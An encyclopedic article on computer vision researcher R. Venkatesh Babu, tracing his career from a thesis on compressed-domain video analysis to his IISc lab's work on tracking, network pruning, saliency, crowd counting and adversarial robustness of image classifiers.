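# R. Venkatesh Babu: career, students and research at IISc's Vision and AI Lab

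## Doctorate, postdoctoral posts and industry, to 2010

R. Venkatesh Babu is a computer vision researcher and professor at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), a research university in Bangalore. He chairs the Department of Computational and Data Sciences (CDS) and leads its Vision and AI Lab.

Computer vision is the part of computing concerned with getting information from images and video, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are and how they move. This is difficult because a computer receives an image only as a grid of numbers, one or a few for each pixel. Much of the field now relies on neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's output on examples with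 the known answers and adjusting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Babu was using small networks of this kind by 2003, but they had a modest role in his work up to 2010. He and his colleagues decided by hand what to measure in an image, and a network, if they used one, learned only the last step from those measurements to an answer.

### The thesis on compressed video

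Babu took his doctorate in IISc's Department of Electrical Engineering, with K. R. Ramakrishnan as supervisor. His thesis, *Compressed domain analysis of video sequences*, addresses the computation needed to decode video before analysing it. Babu (2003) notes that compression shrinks raw video by a factor of 15 to 80 without much loss of quality, so video is normally stored in compressed form. Most analysis methods work on pixels, so they must first rebuild every pixel of every frame, which takes a great deal of computation. Compressed-domain analysis avoids most of this work by using the data in the compressed file directly.

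Those data are useful because of how the MPEG video formats save space. An encoder stores some frames as complete pictures. It divides the frames in between into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and searches a nearby frame for the patch that best matches each block. It then records the offset to that patch, called the motion vector, and any remaining difference. A television frame of 720 by 576 pixels has 414,720 pixels but only 1,620 macroblocks, so a method that reads motion vectors has far less to process. But the vectors are less reliable, because the encoder chooses the match that takes the fewest bits to store, and on a blank wall or a repeating pattern that match may have nothing to do with real movement. Much of the thesis is about getting usable results from these sparse, noisy vectors.

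Babu applied the idea to four tasks: recognising human actions, separating moving objects from a scene, searching collections of video, and building background mosaics.

For the first task he built two systems, both for the same seven actions: walk, run, jump, bend up, bend down, twist right and twist left. One treats an action as a sequence. It filters out stray vectors, summarises the motion over time, and feeds the resulting series to hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model describes a process that passes through a few unobserved stages, each with its own typical observations (the start of a bend produces different motion from the end). Babu trained a separate model for each action and classified a new clip by finding the model that fit it best. He tried three summaries of the vectors: their horizontal and vertical components taken separately, a grid over the two components together,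 and a polar version that sorts vectors by length and direction. The polar version worked best for distinguishing the actions. *Compressed domain action classification using HMM* (Babu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2002) reported recognition above 90%, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven actions.

The second system condenses a whole action into two still pictures instead of using the sequence. The motion history image, an existing idea that Babu adapted to compressed video, records where movement happened and how recently. *Compressed Domain Human Motion Recognition using Motion History Information* (Babu and Ramakrishnan, 2003) added a second picture, named motion flow history, which records how much each macroblock moved. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier, including a neural network, on measurements from both pictures. This system also scored above 90%. The results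 show that motion vectors alone carry enough information to separate simple actions, but the researchers tested on their own recordings, so neither result can be compared directly with other people's.

The second task, object segmentation, means finding which parts of the picture belong to which moving object. In *Video Object Segmentation*, Babu, Ramakrishnan and Srinivasan (2004) used motion vectors as the only cue.

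1. Accumulate. The method takes the motion vectors from several neighbouring frames and projects each one to its correct position in the current frame. Every region then has more evidence behind it than a single frame could supply.
2. Interpolate. Even after accumulation there are gaps between the vectors, so the method fills them in from the surrounding values and obtains a dense field of motion.
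3. Fit motion models. The method assumes that the motion of each object roughly follows an affine model, in which the horizontal and vertical motion at a point $(x, y)$ are $u = a_1 + a_2x + a_3y$ and $v = a_4 + a_5x + a_6y$. Six numbers are enough to describe sliding, turning, stretching and shearing.
4. Track. Once it has the objects in one frame, the method uses their estimated motion to carry them forward to later frames, and so avoids repeating the expensive fitting step.
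5. Refine. The outlines are still coarse at this point, and a last step sharpens them to give precise object boundaries.

Step 3 is circular, because fitting a model to an object requires knowing which vectors belong to the object, and identifying those vectors requires the model. Expectation–maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure, handles this by alternating between two steps. Starting from rough models, it computes the probability that each vector belongs to each model. It then refits the six numbers of every model, weighting each vector by that probability, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. EM cannot determine how many objects there are, so Babu and his co-authors first used a separate clustering step to estimate the number of models from affine motion in blocks of the frame.

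They intended the method for MPEG-4, a standard that lets an encoder code each object in a scene separately once the objects have been found. They supported it with illustrative examples. Because the method relies on motion vectors, it cannot find an object that stands still or moves exactly as the background does.

The video retrieval system uses many of the same techniques. From the accumulated vectors it extracts each object's speed, approximate area and path, as well as the shot's overall amount of motion and camera movement. A user can then search by specifying these values or sketching the path an object should follow. Babu and Ramakrishnan later described the system in a journal article, *Compressed domain video retrieval using object and global motion descriptors* (2007), and connected it to MPEG-7, a standard for describing video content so that people can search it. Because the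 search matches movement and doesn't identify what the objects are, it could find a shot in which something crosses quickly from left to right, but not specifically a shot of a horse.

The fourth task was to build the background mosaic, or sprite, which is one wide picture of a scene assembled from the partial views that a moving camera records. Motion vectors capture both the camera's movement and the movement of anyone walking through the shot, and earlier methods based on motion vectors had not accounted for this. Babu's method first roughly separates foreground from background using K-means clustering, which groups similar vectors. It then estimates the camera's movement from the background vectors only and uses that estimate to place each frame in the mosaic.

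### Trondheim, Rennes and Singapore

The dates of Babu's next posts come from *Expert Profile View*, an Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE) page for which he supplied the text. From September 2003 to June 2004 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. He then moved to INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, in Rennes, and stayed until March 2005. ERCIM, a consortium of European research institutes, funded both fellowships.

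At NTNU he worked with Andrew Perkis on measuring the quality of JPEG images. JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each one separately. Under heavy compression, neighbouring blocks stop matching at their borders and the viewer sees a grid, an effect known as blockiness. The simplest way to measure this damage is to compare the compressed picture with the original. People who receive a picture over a network usually don't have the original, so they need a no-reference measure, which uses only the compressed picture.

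Babu, Bopardikar and Perkis (2004) based the measure in *A perceptual no-reference blockiness metric for JPEG images* on what people notice. It accounts for the size of the brightness step at a block edge, the length of the edge, the detail around it and the brightness of the background. The last two matter because a step that stands out in a clear sky can disappear in foliage. They found that their measure followed the mean opinion score, the average rating that human viewers give an image, more closely than an earlier no-reference measure by Wang and Bovik did.

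In the 2004 version the researchers combined the four factors themselves. *An HVS-based no-reference perceptual quality assessment of JPEG coded images* (Babu and Perkis, 2005) instead used a neural network trained on viewers' ratings, and its predictions came very close to the mean opinion score. *No-reference JPEG-image quality assessment using GAP-RBF* (Babu, Suresh and Perkis, 2007) replaced it with a network that takes its training examples one at a time, adding units when needed and removing those that contribute little. This network can learn from new ratings without disturbing what it has already learned, and it needs little memory. In their tests it beat a no-reference JPEG index and also the structural similarity index, which uses the original image. The network had an advantage of its own over structural similarity, because it had learned from people's ratings of JPEG images, whereas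 structural similarity is a general formula for many kinds of distortion.

In Rennes, Babu worked with Patrick Pérez and Patrick Bouthemy on tracking, which means following one chosen object through a video. Their tracker combines two established trackers that fail in different circumstances.

The first of these uses the sum of squared differences (SSD). It keeps a small image of the object, the template $T$, and searches each new frame $I$ for the displacement $d$ that minimises $\sum_x [I(x+d) - T(x)]^2$. Comparing pixel by pixel means it can find an object that has moved a long way between frames, but it works poorly when the object turns or changes shape, because the template soon goes out of date. Updating the template in every frame adds a little background each time, so the tracker can slowly drift off the object.

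The mean-shift tracker stores only the object's mixture of colours. It starts from the last known position and moves step by step towards the best colour match. A person's coat stays the same colour when they turn sideways, so this description stays valid for much longer than a template does. But the search is local, so if the object no longer overlaps its last known position, there may be no matching colour nearby to guide the tracker.

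SSD handles the long jumps and brings mean shift close enough to work, while mean shift's stable colour description compensates for the rapid changes in the SSD template. *Robust tracking with motion estimation and kernel-based color modelling* (Babu, Pérez and Bouthemy, 2005) combines the two trackers in a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a moving object's position and correcting the prediction with each new measurement.

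Partial occlusion remained a problem. When a lamp post hides half of a pedestrian, the overall colour mixture changes and mean shift goes wrong. Babu, Pérez and Bouthemy addressed this case in *Kernel-based robust tracking for objects undergoing occlusion* (2006). Their full journal account, *Robust tracking with motion estimation and local Kernel-based color modeling* (2007), replaced the single colour description with several local ones, so that the visible parts can still guide the tracker. It also weighted the SSD comparison to prevent drift during partial occlusion. The combined tracker did better than either component alone on fast-moving objects.

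From August 2005 to August 2006 Babu was a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. A paper from that year, *Object-based Surveillance Video Compression using Foreground Motion Compensation* (Babu and Makur, 2006), presents a way to compress video from fixed surveillance cameras. These cameras record almost the same background for hours, so the method separates out the moving objects and codes each one with reference to the previous reconstructed frame. Babu and Makur reported that this took far fewer bits than conventional compression. Babu's thesis had also extracted objects, but from video that was already compressed.

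### Industry in Bangalore

Babu's next posts were all in Bangalore. According to INAE, he was a research consultant to HP Labs from May 2007 to July 2010. He also worked as a research scientist at Yahoo! Labs from July 2007 to December 2008, and as a research consultant to RiverSilica Technologies from January 2009 to April 2010. On his own page, *R. Venkatesh Babu*, he describes this period as a couple of years in industry.

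Little of what he did for these companies is public. The most likely record is a patent, *Slideshow video file detection* (2013), filed on 30 December 2008, in his last days at Yahoo!. It describes a way to recognise videos made up of still pictures, so that a search engine can return them, or other types of video, on request. The method measures how much successive frames differ and how many pixels are active in a portion of the file, then passes both measurements to a trained classifier. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists Venkatesh Radhakrishnan as an inventor. Babu's full name is Venkatesh Babu Radhakrishnan, and the date and subject fit, so this is probably him, though nothing confirms it. Business Standard reported that HP Labs' Bangalore laboratory was working on linking paper with digital documents, simplifying the mobile web and controlling machines by gesture, but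 it did not connect Babu to any of these projects. There is no comparable record of his work for RiverSilica.

He kept publishing academic research in these years. The journal papers on retrieval, JPEG quality and tracking appeared in 2007. The entry *Venkatesh Babu R* in VIDWAN, an Indian database of researchers, also lists a 2008 tracking paper, "Robust object tracking with background-weighted local kernels", which he wrote with Jaideep Jeyakar and his former supervisor Ramakrishnan. Its title suggests the same local approach he had used with Pérez and Bouthemy.

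In April 2010 Babu returned to academia as an assistant professor at the Bangalore centre of the Indian Statistical Institute. He stayed about four months and joined the IISc faculty in August.

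## Founding the lab and the move to deep learning, 2010 to 2017

Babu joined IISc's Supercomputer Education and Research Centre (SERC) as an assistant professor in August 2010 and, according to INAE, became an associate professor in August 2016. By then, a reorganisation of SERC had placed him in a different department. SERC began in 1989 as a hub for computational research. According to IISc's *Department of Computational and Data Sciences (CDS)* (2016), its academic wing became CDS, a new department with its own research degrees. SERC continues as a centre for high-performance computing.

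He founded his research group, the Video Analytics Lab (VAL), between his arrival and June 2013, when the Indian Express reported on it, and probably early in that period. The article, which survives as a repost on the blog FlipBoard (2013), credits his team with more than half a dozen papers in the previous three years, and the Vision and AI Lab lists a doctoral student who started in August 2012.

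The lab changed its name between December 2020 and July 2024 but kept the initials VAL. IISc's *Where Deep Networks fail, and how we can save*, about a NeurIPS 2020 paper, uses the old name, while IISc's *Balancing Act* (2024), about a CVPR 2024 paper, uses "Vision and AI Lab". The lab's page for applicants still has the old name.

### Surveillance and traffic

The lab's first work continued the subject of Babu's thesis. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, an Indian government agency, paid for a project called "Compressed Domain Human Activity Analysis". The Indian Express article said such research might lead to a camera system that detects a fleeing suspect in a crowded market, follows him from one camera to the next, and matches his face and walk against a police database. In 2013 the team had software that recognised faces, walking styles and activities in video with up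 to 90% accuracy. The article did not describe the tests, so it is hard to know how well the software would have worked on a real street.

Sovan Biswas, whose papers appear in the lab's news log, applied the compressed-video approach to crowds. In his thesis, *Motion Based Event Analysis* (2018), he used the motion vectors in H.264 video, a newer format than the ones Babu had studied, to classify human actions, separate the main streams of movement in a crowd, and find unusual events. Like Babu in his own thesis, he aimed to save computation without losing much accuracy.

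Biswas gave up that saving in two further methods, which computed motion from the pixels. One builds a dictionary of the motion patterns usually seen in each part of the scene. It then reconstructs new motion from a few entries and flags the motion as unusual if the error is large. The aim was better accuracy at a reasonable speed.

Avinash Ramakanth, another early student, won IISc's Subramanian Rajalakshmi Medal for the best M.Sc. (Engineering) thesis of 2014–15. He later founded Bright Money, a company in Bangalore.

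In July 2015 IISc announced that the lab had developed a method for detecting traffic offenders. Vision and AI Lab's *Press Coverage* lists the Bangalore Mirror's report on it, headlined "IISc's 'Big Brother' tech that spares no traffic offender". In April 2016 the same newspaper reported on an algorithm for spotting suspicious movements in crowds, a subject close to Biswas's.

### The turn to convolutional networks

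In 2015 the lab's research shifted to deep learning. Until then Babu had mostly relied on measurements designed by hand, as was normal in computer vision. In 2012 a network now known as AlexNet had roughly halved the error rate in a competition to sort photographs into a thousand classes, using measurements it learned from 1.2 million examples. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small learned filters across a whole image.

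Srinivas, Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy of Deep Convolutional Neural Nets for Computer Vision*, explain how filters reduce the number of weights a network needs. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 values. Connecting each value to every unit in a layer of 20,000 takes 800 million weights, while a filter of 11 by 11 pixels needs only 121. The network slides the filter over the image, multiplying and adding at each position, to produce a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Many CNNs then shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which also makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. In AlexNet, the first layers respond to edges and blobs, and the last ones to parts such as eyes and wheels.

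Babu and five of his students wrote the *Taxonomy*, the lab's survey of the field, for people new to the subject. *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* accepted it in December 2015. Earlier that year the lab had released Expresso (Sarvadevabhatla and Babu, 2015), software with a similar purpose. Caffe, then one of the most popular programs for building CNNs, worked mainly through typed commands. Expresso added a graphical interface with separate screens for importing data, designing a network, training it and running experiments. It was free and open source, and the files it produced also worked directly in Caffe.

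### Shrinking a network without its data

Networks as large as AlexNet, which had about 60 million weights, were slow to run and hard to store on small devices. In *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Suraj Srinivas, who was also first author of the survey, and Babu looked for units that a trained network could do without.

A layer whose units feed a single output computes $z = a_1h(W_1^{\top}X) + a_2h(W_2^{\top}X) + \dots$, where $X$ is the input, $W_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, $h$ is the fixed function and $a_i$ is the unit's outgoing weight. If units $i$ and $j$ have identical incoming weights, they always produce the same value, so removing unit $j$ leaves $z$ unchanged as long as $a_j$ is added to $a_i$.

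Real units are rarely identical. Srinivas and Babu therefore worked out how much damage it does to merge two that are only similar. If $z'$ is the output after the merger, then

$$E(z - z')^2 \le a_j^2\,\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert^2\,E\lVert X\rVert^2.$$

The last factor, the average squared size of the input, is the only one that depends on the data, and it is the same for every pair. The method can therefore compare pairs by $a_j^2\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert^2$, which depends only on the weights. It computes this score for all pairs, merges the pair with the lowest score, updates the scores and repeats.

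They first tested the method on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.06% accuracy. Merging away 420 of the 500 units in its largest layer removed 83.5% of the weights and lowered accuracy to 98.35%, while deleting the same number of units at random lowered it to 91.37%. On a close copy of AlexNet, removing 9.3 million of the 60.9 million weights lowered accuracy from 57.84% to 57.68%, and removing 21.3 million, about 35%, lowered it to 55.6%. On a toy spam-detection network, the method took less than a tenth of a second, compared with seven minutes and more than five hours for two older methods that estimate each weight's effect on the error.

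For the larger network, Srinivas and Babu still used labelled images to compare several pruned versions and choose how many units to remove. They acknowledged that a fully data-free method would have to avoid this. They also pruned only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. Later methods have surpassed theirs. *Unified Data-Free Compression* (2023) describes an extension of their method to convolutional layers, and in *RED++* (2021), Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues reported better results than other data-free pruning methods on newer kinds of network.

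### Predicting where people look

A saliency map predicts where people will look in a picture, with high values in the likely places. Older models built the map mainly from colour, contrast and texture, and could be badly wrong. In a photograph of monkeys, they picked out a sheet of white paper and some orange mushrooms, while viewers looked at the monkeys' faces.

In *DeepFix* (2015), Kruthiventi, Ayush and Babu trained a CNN with 20 convolutional layers to predict a map of where people look, directly from the image. Eye-tracking data are scarce, so they initialized the early layers with weights from VGG-16, a network already trained on 1.3 million photographs. They then trained the whole network on 15,000 images in which people had pointed with a mouse at what they wanted to see clearly, followed by smaller sets of real eye movements. Whether something stands out depends on what surrounds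 it, so some of the later filters have gaps between the pixels they sample, which lets them cover a wide area without more weights.

People also tend to look at the middle of a picture whatever it shows. An ordinary CNN has trouble learning this because it applies the same filters everywhere and can't easily tell the centre from a corner. Kruthiventi and his co-authors gave two of the layers 16 extra maps as input. The maps are fixed, and each has its highest values in the middle, with a different horizontal and vertical spread. The network learns weights for the maps during training, so it can combine position with content.

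The main test was MIT300, a set of 300 images whose eye-tracking data the organisers keep private. One of its measures, normalized scanpath saliency, is the average value of the predicted map at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean. DeepFix scored 2.26, compared with 2.12 for the next-best model, a network called SALICON, and 1.24 for a well-known older method. DeepFix scored lower than SALICON, 0.71 to 0.74, on a measure designed to penalise models that favour the centre of the image. On a separate set of images, removing the position maps lowered the scanpath score only from 2.58 to 2.54, though the difference was larger on another measure, which compares the whole predicted map with the true one.

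According to the Vision and AI Lab, DeepFix won the saliency challenge at LSUN 2016, a competition held alongside that year's CVPR conference. *Deep Visual Attention Prediction* (2017) reported a network that beat the leading methods of the time on five eye-tracking datasets. Srinivas Kruthiventi won the same thesis medal as Ramakanth, for 2016–17, and is now a senior applied scientist at Microsoft. Kumar Ayush was a student at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur.

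### Counting crowds and cars

In September 2016 the Deccan Herald reported that Babu's team could estimate the size of a crowd from a single photograph. Babu said that extending the method to video could help planners and event organisers predict the crowd patterns that lead to stampedes. The newspaper wrote that most of the predicted counts were close to the true ones and that the method was more accurate than existing models. The system was probably CrowdNet, which the lab published that year, and the test images match UCF_CC_50, a public set of 50 photographs. However, the lab's next crowd paper lists CrowdNet's average error on that set as 452.5 people, worse than the 419.5 of a 2013 method.

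Murali (2017), in *This automated vehicle counting system could pave the way for shorter, smoother commutes*, describes a related system, TraCount, which Shiv Surya and Babu developed to count vehicles. It combines one deep CNN with two shallow ones that process areas of different sizes. No single filter size suits every car, because cars near the camera look large and distant ones are tiny and often half hidden. On 1,244 traffic images, TraCount reduced the error by more than 4% compared with a baseline.

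Scale is also a problem in crowd counting. *Switching Convolutional Neural Network for Crowd Counting* (Sam, Surya and Babu, 2017) addresses it with Switch-CNN, which divides an image into nine patches and uses a classifier, called the switch, to send each patch to one of three small CNNs. The first filters in these CNNs are 9, 7 or 5 pixels across, depending on the network. The chosen CNN produces a density map in which each head is a small blur that adds up to one, so the sum over the map is the number of people.

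The difficulty in training was that nobody had labelled which CNN should get which patch. Sam and colleagues let the networks sort this out:

1. They trained all three CNNs on all the patches.
2. They then ran every patch through all three and updated only the one whose count came closest. Each CNN gradually specialised.
3. They trained the switch to predict which CNN would do best on a patch.
4. They alternated between training the switch and training the CNNs on the patches it sent them, so that each adapted to the other's mistakes.

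They took the three CNNs from an earlier system, MCNN, which blends the outputs in the same proportions across the whole image, so comparing the two systems is a fairly direct test of the switching. The errors below are the average difference between the predicted and true number of people in an image.

| Test set | MCNN error | Switch-CNN error | Patches sent to the best CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A (dense crowds) | 110.2 | 90.4 | 73.2% |
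| ShanghaiTech B (streets) | 26.4 | 21.6 | 76.3% |
| UCF_CC_50 (very dense crowds) | 377.6 | 318.1 | 54.3% |
| WorldExpo'10 (surveillance video) | 11.6 | 9.4 | 52.7% |
| UCSD (one sparse scene) | 1.07 | 1.62 | 60.9% |

Switching helped wherever density varied. It did not help on UCSD, where a single camera recorded between 11 and 46 people at a time and density varied little. Training sorted the patches largely by density, although nothing in the procedure specified this, and produced a lower error than sorting them by density by hand, which gave 94.9 on ShanghaiTech A. A perfect switch would have reduced the error to 51.4, but that figure is optimistic because always picking the CNN with the closest count requires knowing the true count.

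*A Survey of Recent Advances in CNN-based Single Image Crowd Counting* (2017) already included Switch-CNN, but by 2020 even Babu's lab had moved from estimating density to finding and measuring individual heads in dense crowds. Deepak Babu Sam, who shared first authorship of Switch-CNN with Surya, began his doctorate in January 2016 and worked on both projects. He defended his thesis in April 2021 and went to Qualcomm.

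### Guessing sketches

Ravi Kiran Sarvadevabhatla, the student behind Expresso, also worked on getting a computer to play a game like Pictionary, in which one player draws and another guesses the word. *Game of Sketches* (2018) uses existing drawings of 160 kinds of object, for which the order of the pen strokes is known. The researchers showed the drawings to online volunteers stroke by stroke, and at each point a volunteer could type a new guess or keep the previous one. The team used these changing guesses, including the wrong ones, to train recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps.

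Sarvadevabhatla won a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship in 2016, when his proposal was one of four selected from 31 across India. His 2018 thesis won an IISc medal and a national dissertation award from the pattern recognition society IUPRAI. He is now an associate professor at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad.

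## Adversarial robustness and learning without data, 2017 to 2023

The convolutional networks that Babu's lab adopted in 2015 have a weakness that other researchers had described a year earlier. A small, computed change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a network give a wrong answer while a person notices little or nothing. If $f(x)$ is the label that a network gives to image $x$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$, with a limit on how much any pixel value may change. The lab usually set this limit at 8 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

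To find an adversarial perturbation, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts an image's pixels in small steps that increase the network's error. Most attacks repeat this process for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to, so the attacker can compute it once and use it on images they have never seen. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify perturbed images correctly.

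### A universal perturbation made without images

Konda Reddy Mopuri, one of Babu's doctoral students, led the lab's early work on universal perturbations. The existing method, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needed thousands of training images, which an attacker may not have. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu computed the perturbation from the trained network alone, much as Srinivas and Babu had pruned a network without its training data.

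Without images there are no labels to change, so the researchers chose a different target. They fed the perturbation into the network by itself and tried to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. If $l_i(\delta)$ is the output of layer $i$ and $K$ is the number of layers, the method minimises

$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \lVert l_i(\delta)\rVert_2 .$$

The idea is that a pattern which sets off many filters on its own will also set them off when added to a photograph, and will drown out the useful responses. In one network, the researchers found that the relative change the pattern caused in each layer's output grew from layer to layer. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the method as an extension of Fast Feature Fool, the group's earlier attack, which used each layer's average response instead of the response's overall size.

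The optimisation starts from a pattern of random noise. Pixels soon reach the limit of 10 and stop changing, so whenever this happens the method halves every pixel value and continues. It stops when the pattern no longer gets better at fooling the network on 1,000 images from an unrelated collection.

A perturbation that works alone may be too weak when added to a real photograph, whose pixel values are much larger. In a second version, the researchers therefore added the perturbation to random noise with the same average as the training images and roughly the same range. They still considered this data-free, although it requires knowing the average.

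They tested both versions on six networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changed.

| Network | Random noise | No data | Average and range only | Moosavi-Dezfooli's method, with training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 93.1 |
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 78.5 |
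| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 37.3 | 84.0 |

The older method was stronger on every network when it had the right training images, and more than twice as strong on ResNet-152, but it depended heavily on those images. When Mopuri and his co-authors used photographs of places to attack a GoogLeNet trained on objects, the method's fooling rate fell to 28.2%. It reached only 10.6% when they replaced the photographs with random noise in the right range, hardly better than adding random noise to the picture.

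The rates in the table are for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the target network. They average 69.24% for the version with the average and range. In a black-box attack, the attacker makes the perturbation on one network and uses it against another. The average rate for these attacks was 45.13%, which is still high, though all the networks were trained on the same set of photographs.

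Because the method doesn't use labels, it also works on networks that don't classify whole images. The researchers tried it on four networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as person or background. The usual score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 46.2 to 10.4 on the weakest of the four networks and from 74.9 to 58.7 on the most accurate. They also attacked two versions of a network that estimates distance from a single street photograph. The share of pixels with an acceptable estimate dropped from 83% to 46% in one version and from 80% to 66% in the other.

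One simple defence, saving the images as medium-quality JPEGs, reduced the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 71.4% to 41.8% but also lowered the network's accuracy on unperturbed images from 69.7% to 64.2%.

A fooling rate counts every changed label equally, even a change from one dog breed to a similar one. Mopuri's *Research related to the Robustness aspect of DNNs* lists a 2020 paper with Vaisakh Shaj and Babu that proposes measures of how much the new label differs from the old one in appearance and meaning.

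Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) found in *FDA* that a network's inner layers still retain much of an image's original content after existing attacks. They designed the Feature Disruptive Attack to corrupt that content by weakening strong responses and strengthening weak ones at every layer. The attack lowered an image-captioning system's score from 103.2 to 4.9, even though the researchers computed the perturbations only on the image network from which the system had been developed. Three older attacks lowered the score to between 47 and 49.

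By 2019 Mopuri was at the University of Edinburgh. He gave a seminar on universal perturbations at IIT Hyderabad, announced as *Peeking into the Pool of Input-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), and later joined the faculty there. He published with Babu again in 2026.

### Measuring and improving robustness

The lab also worked on defences, which are hard to evaluate. The relevant measure is worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the most damaging perturbation allowed. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so an attack gives only an upper bound on this accuracy, and a weak attack makes a poor defence look good.

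*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, by Sriramanan, Addepalli, Arya Baburaj and Babu, appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It presents a way to test defences, the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), and a way to strengthen them. A standard attack follows the direction in which the error rises fastest at the start, which may lead towards a class that is hard to reach. A picture of a cat might be easy to turn into a dog, but if the first steps lead towards "frog", the attack can reach the limit on how much it may change the picture before it causes an error. The usual remedy is to repeat the attack from many random starting points or to aim at each wrong class in turn, and both are slow.

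GAMA instead changes the quantity that the attack tries to increase. Let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes for the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the perturbed image and $y$ the correct class. The attack maximises

$$\max_{j \neq y} p_j(\tilde{x}) - p_y(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \lVert p(\tilde{x}) - p(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first two terms give the margin by which the strongest wrong class leads the correct one, and the attack succeeds once this margin is positive. The last term rewards any large shift in the probabilities, giving more weight to classes whose probabilities have already moved far, which helps the attack find a promising direction early. Its weight $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the remaining steps maximize only the margin.

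The researchers tested GAMA mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. On one well-known robust network, a standard 100-step attack reduced accuracy to 55.61%, and GAMA reduced it to 53.29%. Most of that difference came from using the margin, an older idea, which by itself reduced accuracy to 53.94%. Adding the new term lowered it only slightly further, to 53.73%, and the rest of the gain came from other changes, including the kind of random noise the attack starts from. However, GAMA outperformed every other attack of its type on all ten networks in the comparison, and it took about a sixth of the time of the closest competitor. A single run on a moderately sized network took around five minutes.

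The paper's defence, Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), is meant to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Strong adversarial training computes a multi-step attack on every training image, and each step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training update. Single-step training uses only one step, but a network can learn to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. In the researchers' tests, a network trained with the oldest single-step method classified 96.94% of images correctly under a one-step attack, a higher share than on clean images, and none under a 100-step attack.

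GAT makes it harder for the network to do this. For each image, the method adds some random noise and takes one large step that increases both the classification error and the shift in the output probabilities. It then trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same probabilities for the perturbed one. The second requirement makes the network's output change more smoothly near training images, so a single step gives a better estimate of the worst case. In alternate rounds, the attack increases only the classification error, so that the network trains on more varied perturbations.

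The comparison below uses ResNet-18, a network of moderate size. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8.

| Training | Attack steps | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 92.30% | 0.00% |
| Oldest single-step method | one | 92.89% | 0.00% |
| Fast single-step method of Wong and colleagues | one | 82.83% | 43.12% |
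| GAT | one | 80.49% | 47.30% |
| Standard multi-step training | several | 82.67% | 44.57% |
| TRADES, a stronger multi-step method | several | 81.73% | 48.75% |

GAT training took about two hours. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, GAT reached 50.27%, while TRADES reached 53.18%. GAT therefore recovered most of the benefit of methods that need more computation, but a network is still far from secure if it withstands half of the attacks on tiny pictures and misclassifies 15% of the pictures when there is no attack.

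*Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) trained several single-step methods for longer and found that GAT avoided catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness. But GAT's best result there was 45.29% under a 50-step attack, well below the 53% that Sriramanan and colleagues had reported for comparable attacks, and its robustness was much lower at the end of training than at its peak. The gap suggests that GAT's results depend a good deal on the training schedule. Catastrophic overfitting has remained a problem for single-step training generally. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), which cites work by Vivek and Babu on the subject, reports that adding suitable noise to the attack reduces the overfitting without extra computation, but that the problem returns when larger perturbations are allowed.

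AutoAttack has become the standard test, and its figures for GAT were about half a point lower than GAMA's. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, is based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of the accuracy that robust networks lose on ordinary images, counted 98 networks in the ranking for the CIFAR-10 test used above. In an April 2026 copy of the ranking, a network with 59.53% was in 36th place. *Auto-ART* (2026) used 43.21%, for the fast method of Wong and colleagues, as a baseline and 70.69% as the state of the art, although the strongest networks published by 2024 had already reached roughly 75%. After more than a decade of work, the best defences therefore still fail on about a quarter of the images in this small, much-studied test. These figures are not directly comparable with GAT's, because much of the progress has come from larger networks and millions of extra training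 images, many of them synthetic.

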